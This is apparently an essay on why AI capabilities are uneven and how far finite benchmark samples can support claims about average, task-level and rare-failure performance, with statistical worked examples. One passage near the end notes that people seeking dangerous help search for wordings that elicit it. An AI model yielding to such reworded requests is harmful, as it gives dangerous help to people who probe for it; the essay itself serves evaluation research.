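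Epoch AI's finding that progress on mathematics and programming sped up after reasoning models arrived fits this account. But WeirdML, the one measure on which progress did not clearly speed up, is also a coding benchmark. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) likewise observes that recent gains are concentrated in mathematics, code and formal proof, where checks are easy to run and reliable. Benchmarks are also easiest to write in these fields, so progress there is easier to see. Few benchmarks would show an equal improvement in giving tactful advice.

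Clock reading is a problem for the simplest version of the theory. A program can draw a million clocks and mark every answer, yet even the best model misread most clocks when ClockBench launched. Karpathy's later refinement could explain this. According to a machine-written summary of an interview with him, reposted by MarketNews, ability also depends on which tasks laboratories emphasise in training. ClockBench scores rose sharply over the following year, which could mean that laboratories had started to work on the problem.

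The refinement makes the theory more plausible but harder to test. Outsiders can't see what a laboratory emphasised, so they could attribute any weakness on a checkable task to neglect. A laboratory could test the theory properly by training a model on a random half of a set of checkable tasks and comparing its progress on the two halves.

Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, model limited training effort mathematically. Each training step slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, and a skill improves only to the extent that the adjustment helps it. They prove that if a few skills receive most of the adjustment, gains will be uneven. The proof assumes that a skill's share of the adjustment largely determines its gain, so the result follows almost directly from the assumption. Their analysis of overlap between skills is more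 useful. If training on code also improves legal reasoning, concentrating on code need not leave legal reasoning behind. They also predict that uneven adjustment early in training will be followed by uneven ability later, which a laboratory could test.

Training that rewards correct answers can also leave a model with weaknesses within a field. If only the final answer is checked, the model is rewarded for right answers even when its reasoning is poor. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026), researchers trained models this way on 40 tasks and measured how much their answers depended on the reasoning they wrote out. The dependence fell on 19 of the tasks, about what we would expect if training had no consistent effect on it. It rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. The researchers suspect that models can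 solve many of the other tasks without reasoning. If so, a high score on those tasks is weak evidence of how a model would do on versions that require reasoning.

### What reaches the model

A model can also fail because its input omits or obscures details it needs. Software splits text into tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words, and gives the model a number for each. A model that receives a word as a single token doesn't receive its letters, so it must have learned the spelling in training.

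Tokenization, a popular explanation for mistakes in counting letters, doesn't explain every mistake. McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-4 a list of 30 letters and a list of 29, and it answered 30 both times. They had also asked it to spell 1,000 words that were each a single token, and it spelled 99.9% of them correctly, so it had the spelling information. The number 30 is much more common in text than 29, so the mistake fits their account that models make more errors when the correct answer is less likely to appear in text. If tokenization were the cause, errors would depend on how words are split into tokens, not on how common the answer is.

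Models lose detail in images in a different way. They usually divide an image into small patches and convert each patch into a list of numbers, which may not preserve the exact angle of a thin line. This could be why models trained on artificial clocks still struggled when the hands were thinner. It would also fit DeepMind's finding in Humanity's First Exam that longer reasoning helped little with visual errors.

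Testers can check whether a model is failing because of how a problem is presented by giving it the same problem in two forms. Scale Labs' *EnigmaEval* does this with 1,161 puzzles from puzzle-solving competitions, each available in its original layout and as a human-made transcription. A model that solves only the transcription probably has trouble reading the page, while one that fails both versions probably has trouble with the puzzle itself.

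### Intermediate steps learned in part

A model can receive all the information it needs for a calculation and still not learn every step. Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, studied this with a made-up game in which he knew the correct answer to every possible question. The paper is a single preprint from October 2026, and its networks have about 40,000 parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), while large language models have billions.

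Each board in the game has five slots and four weights, and each weight goes into one slot. The lower calculation adds up the weight in each slot. The upper calculation uses only the total in slot 1.

1. If the total is 12 or less, the board is low, and if it is 24 or more, the board is high. Anything between is neutral.
2. A high board turns a hidden switch on, a low board turns it off, and a neutral board leaves it alone.
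3. When the switch is off, the next board has a 50% chance of being low and a 25% chance of being high. When it is on, these chances are reversed.

Tsiokos trained networks only to predict the chances for the next board. He then tested which totals he could recover with probes, which estimate quantities from a network's internal numbers. The probes recovered the slot 1 total on 97–98% of new boards, compared with 26–37% before training. For the other four slots, which the prediction never uses, recovery fell from 24–37% to 5–10%. The networks had kept the part of the lower calculation that their training rewarded. The other totals had become harder to read, though the failed probes don't prove they were gone.

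Errors clustered near the cutoffs. In a later set of three networks, Tsiokos found 473 misclassified boards. Of these, 433 had a slot 1 total within one unit of a cutoff, although such boards are only 3.8% of all possible boards. A small error in the total changes the answer when the total is 12 but not when it is 5.

The networks' average error was tiny, but their errors on some sequences of boards were very large. Tsiokos measured error as half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and correct probabilities. By that measure, the "on" and "off" probabilities are 0.25 apart, and the first networks' worst errors were 0.25 to 0.26, about as large as if the network had the switch in the wrong position.

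Gaps in training data can't explain all of the unevenness. In one comparison, Tsiokos trained networks on identical data and gave each the exact totals in one of two forms. Three networks that received each total as a separate category misread 0, 0 and 2 boards, while three that received it as a fraction misread 317, 121 and 10. A fraction may be harder to use because the network has to place a sharp boundary between nearly equal numbers. In another experiment, he took networks that calculated every total correctly and trained them further on the prediction alone. After one update, they got all five totals right on only 13, 2 and 11 of 128 sample boards. If larger models behave similarly, training for one skill could damage another.

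Multiplication is a second example of a missing step. To multiply two four-digit numbers, a person writes down partial results and adds them up later. Researchers at the University of Chicago and elsewhere found that standard training doesn't teach a model to store and reuse those results (*Why can’t powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?*, University of Chicago). *এআই কেন সাধারণ গুণ করতে ভুল করে*, an article in the Bengali magazine Kishor Alo, reports that models with standard training got less than 1% of four-digit multiplications right, while models also trained to keep track of the running sum got 99% right.

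Extra training on the intermediate step didn't help in the same way in Tsiokos's game. Networks that he also trained to output the totals made 473 to 815 category errors, compared with 58 to 328 for networks trained on the prediction alone. The errors fell sharply only when he fed those totals into the prediction. Teaching a model a step may therefore help little unless the model uses that step to reach its answer.

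### Training that reduces fragility

Some kinds of training make models less sensitive to how a problem is worded. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compression*, took 100 problems from American mathematics contests and wrote three paraphrases of each. They gave models 16 attempts at each paraphrase and counted a paraphrase as solved if at least one attempt succeeded. The table compares versions of two small open models at different stages of training.

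| Model and stage | Solved in at least one paraphrase | Solved in all three |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, after text prediction only | 53% | 26% |
| Qwen3-4B, after the researchers' training | 75% | 58% |
| Qwen3-4B, final version released by its developer | 89% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, after text prediction only | 22% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, after the researchers' training | 46% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, final version released by its developer | 45% | 20% |

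Some of Qwen's improvement comes from solving more problems in any wording, but it also became less sensitive to wording. When it had been trained only to predict text, it failed at least one paraphrase of 51% of the problems it could solve. The final version did so for 6%.

The measure is lenient. A model that solves a paraphrase on one attempt in five has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts, so the final Qwen model could still fail many attempts. The results show that it can solve the problem in each wording, but not that it does so reliably.

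The final Qwen model learned by imitating larger models rather than by practising with automatic checks. DeepSeek's final version did practise with automatic checks, but it was no less fragile than the version the researchers had trained on worked solutions. This is only weak evidence against the idea that checkable rewards make models robust, because DeepSeek's developers started from a different version and the comparison involves just one model that practised this way.

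### Known in advance or found by testing

McCoy and colleagues chose tasks that they reasoned would be hard for a text predictor, and GPT-4 did struggle with them. This shows that testers can identify some weak spots in advance, even without access to a model's training data. The theory predicted that uncommon shifts would be harder than common ones, but the researchers had to run the tests to learn that accuracy would fall from 82% to 2%.

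Even complete knowledge of a task may not be enough to explain a model's errors on it. Tsiokos knew every rule of his game and could inspect everything inside his networks. He examined 42 sequences of boards on which they had made substantial errors. Of these errors, 20 coincided with a misreading of the current board, 3 came from how the network carried information forward, and 19 he could not explain.

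Testers of commercial models know much less. They can still look first at rare versions of common tasks, fine visual detail and cases close to a cutoff. How much this helps depends on what share of a model's failures occur there. If most do, a tester can find them with a modest number of well-chosen tasks. People will find the rest only by happening to try tasks the model fails.

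## What a finite sample can support

When a tester can't tell from a model's training where it is weak, she has to rely on a sample of tasks. How much that sample supports depends on which of the four conclusions from the driving test she wants to draw.

### The average

Suppose that a tester draws 500 items at random from a task population and gives each to a model once, and the model solves 450 of them. The score is 90%. Its standard error, which is roughly how far a score from a random sample tends to land from the true average, is

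√(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*) = √(0.9 × 0.1 / 500) = 1.3 percentage points.

About 95% of samples give a score within two standard errors of the model's true average, so the tester can estimate that this average is between about 87% and 93%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting the standard error beside every score.

The formula uses only the score and the number of items. It has no term for unevenness because a model will solve a randomly chosen item on a single try 90% of the time whether it has a 90% chance on every item or always solves 90% of them and always fails the rest.

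Unevenness does matter if the tester tries each item several times. Four attempts per item would cut the standard error from 1.3 points to 0.7 for a model with a 90% chance on every item, but would not reduce it for a model that always gets the same result on the same item. In Miller's intermediate example, the chance of solving an item is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Two attempts then reduce the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, four reduce it by half, and no number reduces it by more than two-thirds. If new items cost no more than repeats, they are the better choice for a tester who wants only the average.

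Testers sometimes try to remove chance by lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. Miller advises against this. At a temperature of zero, a model that had a 55% chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is always right, and one that had a 45% chance is always wrong. The chance variation becomes differences between questions, which repeated attempts can't reduce. Average accuracy may also change. If the model's chances were spread evenly between one-third and 1, its accuracy would rise from 67% to 75%, and the test would no longer measure the accuracy users get at the normal setting.

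So far, the 500 items have been unrelated, but many benchmarks contain task families, such as several questions about one passage. If the 500 items form 125 families of four, each item's result partly repeats those of three others, and the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 3*r*, where *r* is the correlation between results within a family. The standard error becomes 2.2 points when *r* is 0.6 and 1.5 points when *r* is 0.1. If the items in each family always succeeded or failed together, the 500 items would provide only as much information as 125 unrelated items.

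When a model is locally jagged, its success on one version of a task only weakly predicts its success on another, so the correlation within a family of versions is low. Each added version therefore gives nearly as much information as an unrelated item would. On a test made of such families, local jaggedness makes the model's average easier to estimate.

Miller measured the effect of such groups using Anthropic's models.

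| Benchmark | Items | Groups | Standard error, allowing for groups | Standard error, ignoring groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 1.34 | 0.44 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 problems | 1.62 | 0.86 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.51 | 0.46 |

On MGSM, the variance was about 3.5 times what a tester would have calculated by ignoring the groups. With ten versions of each problem, that implies a correlation of roughly 0.3 within each group, and the 2,500 items carried about as much information as 700 unrelated ones.

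Buyers often care more about which of two models is better than about one model's average. If a second model solves 88% of the same 500 items, the gap is two points. Its standard error is also two points if the tester treats the scores as separate samples, so the gap could easily be luck. Miller recommends comparing the models item by item, since some items are usually hard for both. If their results have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls to 1.4, and a two-point gap becomes statistically significant at about 940 items instead of 1,900. This comparison does not reduce the error if the models' weaknesses are unrelated. *evalci* (2026), a paper about a software library for these methods, reanalysed a public ranking of several models and reports that a third of the gaps between neighbours were not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

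### Generalisability theory

Educational psychologists have long treated a test as a random sample from a domain of possible items. Generalisability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, applies the same reasoning to every other feature of a test that could have been different. Classical test theory puts all error into a single term, as *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains, whereas generalisability theory divides it among sources such as items, markers and occasions.

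The theory's target is the universe score, a test-taker's average over every item, marker and occasion that the tester would accept. In the simplest case, several models try the same *n* items, and the generalisability coefficient is

*V*(models) / (*V*(models) + *V*(models × items) / *n*).

*V*(models) is the variance between the models' universe scores. *V*(models × items) is the variance from chance and from different models doing better on different items. If the coefficient is close to 1, a different sample of items would rank the models in much the same way. If it is close to 0, the ranking mostly reflects which items the tester happened to pick.

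Jaggedness affects this formula only when models have different weak spots. If three models are all good at mathematics and bad at reading clocks, by the same margins, the second variance is zero and any sample will rank them correctly. Their scores will still vary with the number of clock questions. A second measure, the index of dependability, treats that variation as error too, by adding the variance in item difficulty to the denominator. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) reports both measures for software that marks essays. A buyer needs the first measure to choose between models, and the index of dependability to judge whether a model meets a fixed requirement such as 95% accuracy.

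*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applied generalisability theory to five models on four safety benchmarks, each run with four kinds of scaffold (or harness). The generalisability coefficient was 0.25, so only about a quarter of the variance in the models' average scores reflected differences that would hold with other benchmarks and scaffolds. About 59% of all the random variance came from different models doing well on different benchmarks. The study projects that twelve benchmarks and eight scaffolds would raise the coefficient to only 0.51. With five models, though, the 95% interval for the coefficient runs from 0 to 0.88, so the ranking could be anywhere from useless to good.

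Adding items also does not reduce some kinds of error. Testers often have a language model judge open-ended answers, and a judge may favour one system's answers over another's. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that only more judges, not more items, reduce this error. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Error from the choice of items and the wording of prompts shrinks as testers add items and wordings. Error from the scoring method or the temperature shrinks only if testers repeat the evaluation with different methods or temperatures.

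### Small samples of large benchmarks

When a benchmark already has full results, researchers can check how well small samples work by estimating the score from part of the data and comparing the estimate with the complete score. Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) did this in *tinyBenchmarks* for MMLU, a multiple-choice test with about 14,000 questions on 57 subjects. They used earlier models' results to estimate each question's difficulty and the abilities it requires. They then grouped similar questions, chose 100 to represent the groups, and used a new model's answers on those 100 to predict its answers on the rest. The estimates missed the full score by about two points on average.

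For a model that scores 65%, an estimate from 100 randomly drawn questions would be off by nearly four points on average. The careful selection roughly halves that error, but only if the new model finds the same questions hard as earlier models did. Polo and colleagues expect larger errors for models that fail simple questions while answering complicated ones, which is close to a definition of jaggedness. They tested 40 models specialised in fields such as code, biology and finance. The recommended method got only slightly worse on these models, while a simpler method, which grouped questions by which earlier models had answered them correctly, got clearly worse.

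Random sampling doesn't depend on new models resembling old ones, and it loses surprisingly little accuracy. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 70 benchmarks. On the 44 text benchmarks, using 10% of the items, the average error was 3.17 points for random subsets and 3.26 for the tinyBenchmarks method. On ten benchmarks for AI agents, the errors were 5.48 and 5.96.

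The drawback is that a random subset is occasionally unrepresentative. The same items tend to be hard for different models, so a subset that happens to be easy raises every model's score, and testing more models doesn't average the error away. Ling and colleagues reduce the risk by drawing many random subsets and keeping the one on which a few cheap models score closest to their average on a larger pool. This lowered the error on text benchmarks from 3.17 to 2.67 points.

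A subset that estimates the average score well may still miss failures on easy tasks. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) reports that one selection method concentrates on questions of medium difficulty, so it leaves out many easy ones. All these studies also use the full benchmark as the ground truth, but a subset that matches MMLU perfectly is no more representative of what users ask than MMLU is.

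### One new task

The learner driver's second question was whether she would manage the five-way junction beside her new office. Suppose the examiner has seen her handle a similar junction. For a model that solves 90% of items overall, the chance of success on an item after success on its sibling is

*p* + *r* × (1 − *p*) = 0.9 + 0.1*r*.

After one success, the chance of success on a sibling is 96% when the family correlation *r* is 0.6 and 91% when it is 0.1. The tester's best estimate before the test was 90%, so she learns almost nothing from a success when the model is locally jagged (*r* = 0.1). Failures are more informative. After one failure, the chance of success on a sibling is 0.9 × (1 − *r*), which is 36% when *r* is 0.6 and 81% when it is 0.1.

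| | Family correlation 0.6 | Family correlation 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the average, from 125 families of four | 2.2 points | 1.5 points |
| Chance of success after one sibling succeeds | 96% | 91% |
| Chance of success after one sibling fails | 36% | 81% |
| Siblings that must succeed in a row before the next has a 99% chance | 6 | 81 |

The last row assumes that a model's chance of success varies between families according to a beta distribution, a standard choice, and that items within a family are independent once that family's chance of success is fixed. Another distribution would change the exact counts. The two models' counts differ so much because a few successes are enough to show that the first model is in one of its strong families, while the second has hardly any families in which it is nearly certain to succeed.

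With only one attempt per item, a tester can't tell whether a low correlation comes from jaggedness or from chance. A model with a 90% chance of answering each item correctly has a correlation of zero but isn't jagged. The published family scores from Humanity's First Exam are ambiguous in the same way.

A firm that will give a model the same task thousands of times can test that task directly, which avoids most of the need to infer ability from other tasks. For a task that nobody has tried yet, the firm has only the model's results on similar tasks and its average score.

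### Tasks outside the test

The standard error accounts for chance in which tasks were sampled, but not for tasks that had no chance of being sampled. Suppose 20% of what users will ask lies outside the test, and the model scores 95% on the part the test covers. If it fails everything else, its true average is 0.8 × 95% = 76%. If it succeeds at everything else, its true average is 96%. Without further assumptions, the tester can say only that the average lies somewhere between the two.

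The range is 20 points wide because 20% of use is outside the test, and a million more items of the tested kind would not narrow it. The tester can narrow it with assumptions. If the untested tasks are no easier for the model than the tested ones, the upper end falls to 95%. If she can also justify assuming that the model solves at least 70% of the untested tasks, the lower end rises to 90%.

Scores on other benchmarks can help justify such claims. *SimBA* (2025) used models' scores on a few representative datasets to predict their scores on the remaining datasets in three collections, with small errors. For two of the collections, one dataset was enough. Zhou and colleagues' demand ratings also carried over to unfamiliar benchmarks. But SimBA's predictions rely on results from earlier models that had already taken the missing tests, so the method can't be used for a kind of task that no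 model has tried. The results from *Safety Under Scaffolding* also suggest that a model's standing on one safety benchmark may not carry over to another.

Testing a small sample from the missing 20% usually narrows the estimate more than arguing about how the model would perform there. If the model tries 25 of those tasks and solves 15, the estimate for the whole population becomes 88%, with a margin of about four points either way. The 25 tasks shrink a 20-point range to about eight points because they come from the part of the population the tester knew nothing about.

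This calculation assumes that the tester knows how much of real use her test covers, and benchmark scores rarely come with that information. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences.

- 7.0% chose their items only by random sampling, meaning that their makers defined a space of tasks and drew from it at random. Including those that combined it with other methods, the share was 17.1%.
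- 12.3% relied entirely on convenience sampling, which means using whatever data was easy to get. Another 27.0% used it for part of the benchmark.
- 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The percentages are approximate because reviewers who independently read the same paper agreed only moderately. Bean and colleagues illustrate the problem with AIME, a school mathematics contest. Contestants can't use calculators, so the question writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on these questions wouldn't predict how well it handles larger numbers, however many questions the tester used.

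When a tester knows what users ask for, she can correct some of the mismatch without new items by reweighting the scores. If a model scores 98% on mathematics and 80% on letter-writing, its average on a benchmark split evenly between the two is 89%. For a firm whose requests are one-tenth mathematics and nine-tenths letter-writing, the weighted average is about 82%. Reweighting works only for kinds of task that the benchmark includes, and only if its publisher reports a separate score for each.

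### Knowledge points and gaps

The best-known theoretical argument that benchmarks overstate the ability of jagged models also rests on a mismatch between test items and users' tasks. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, makes this argument in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*. His model has three parts.

1. Tasks lie along a line, with similar tasks close together. The correct answer to each task is a number, and the expected difference between two answers grows with the distance between the tasks.
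2. The AI knows the correct answer at certain places on the line, which Gans calls knowledge points. They are scattered at random, with gaps of different lengths between them.
3. For a task in a gap, the AI interpolates, meaning that it picks the value on a straight line between the answers at either end. Its expected squared error is zero at the ends and largest in the middle. Averaged over the gap, it is one-sixth of the gap's length.

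Gans compares this to a bridge whose planks sag between its supports. One span is 2 metres long and the next is 8 metres, so an engineer would calculate an average span of 5 metres. But someone crossing the bridge spends 20% of the distance on the short span and 80% on the long one, so the average span she experiences is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. If she is willing to cross only when spans are under 6 metres, she would be wrong to set out based on the engineer's average. Statisticians call this effect the inspection paradox, and it also explains why passengers wait longer for irregular buses than the average interval suggests.

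Gans treats a larger AI model as one with more knowledge points. Adding a support at the midpoint of every span halves each one, and the experienced average drops to 3.4 metres. The walker still covers 80% of the distance on the longer spans, and the experienced average is still 1.36 times the plain average. If the knowledge points are scattered completely at random, that ratio is 2 however many there are. The AI's errors therefore shrink everywhere as it grows, but they stay just as uneven relative to their average.

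This result depends on new points following the same pattern as the old ones. A developer who can see the weak spots can do better, as the arithmetic for one extra support shows.

| Spans (metres) | Plain average | Experienced average |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 8 | 5.0 | 6.8 |
| Twice as many supports: 1, 1, 4, 4 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| One support added to the short span: 1, 1, 8 | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| One support added to the long span: 2, 4, 4 | 3.3 | 3.6 |

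The last two bridges have the same plain average, but the walker is much safer on the second. Gans argues that as a model grows, closing the remaining gaps becomes a better use of effort relative to adding points everywhere.

Gans assumes that a benchmark has one item for each gap, so it counts the 2-metre span as heavily as the 8-metre one. When the points are scattered randomly, the average squared error on such a benchmark is half what users experience. But Gans notes that the discrepancy disappears if the tester draws items uniformly from the line, as users do in the model. Of ten random positions on the bridge, about eight fall on the long span, and the average over all ten is correct. The argument therefore applies to badly chosen items but not to random sampling.

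It is unclear whether real benchmarks err in this direction. DeepMind kept only questions that a model had failed, which lowers scores. Real users may also bring mostly common requests, which training data covers well, so they may meet fewer long gaps than someone who picks tasks evenly along the line. In either case, the remedy is to sample test items in the same proportions as the tasks users bring.

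In Gans's model, the AI's error changes continuously along the line, so the AI isn't locally jagged in the strict sense. Two tasks that are close enough together get nearly the same error, and a user with a map of the knowledge points would know where to expect large errors. Gans shows that such a user benefits from the AI even when its average error is too high for someone without the map to rely on it.

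### Rare and serious failures

A sample gives the least support to the fourth conclusion from the driving test, that the learner has no serious failing. Suppose a model always fails on one task in a thousand. The chance that 1,000 random items include none of those tasks is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or 37%. If the model fails them only half the time, the chance of seeing no failures rises to 61%. If it always fails them, but the 1,000 items are 250 families of four and the weakness affects whole families, the chance is 78%, because the test has only 250 independent opportunities to find the weakness.

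A tester who sees no failures in *n* tests can ask how common failures could be. She solves (1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05 to find the failure rate *q* at which she would have only a 5% chance of seeing none. The answer is close to 3/*n*.

| Random items, with no failures | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

In Reynolds's example, a law firm checks 200 AI-drafted memos and finds no invented citations. As many as one memo in 67 could still contain one, which would be 150 memos a year if the firm produces 10,000. A 98.5% success rate might be excellent for a model that suggests restaurants, but a court may not forgive the lawyer for any of the 150 memos.

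By the same arithmetic, a learner driver who handles all 20 situations on her test could still fail in one in seven situations overall. An examiner can discount this possibility because of what she knows about other drivers. A tester knows much less about a new AI model, so she has to rely more on the numbers in the table.

The arithmetic also applies only to failures that users come across by accident. If the failure is helping with something dangerous, a person who wants that help will look for wording that produces it and then use that wording every time. Even an accurate measurement of how often ordinary requests trigger the failure is therefore of little use in predicting how often that person will succeed.

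Targeted tests can find a rare weakness with far fewer items than random tests. Suppose the tester suspects one kind of task, such as reading thin clock hands, which makes up 2% of use. If the whole weakness lies there, it affects one in twenty of those tasks, and the chance that 100 random items of that kind all miss it is 0.6%. The random test missed it 37% of the time with ten times as many items. If the model succeeds on all 100 targeted items, she can put an upper limit of about 3% on the failure rate for those tasks, but she has learned nothing about the other 98% of use.
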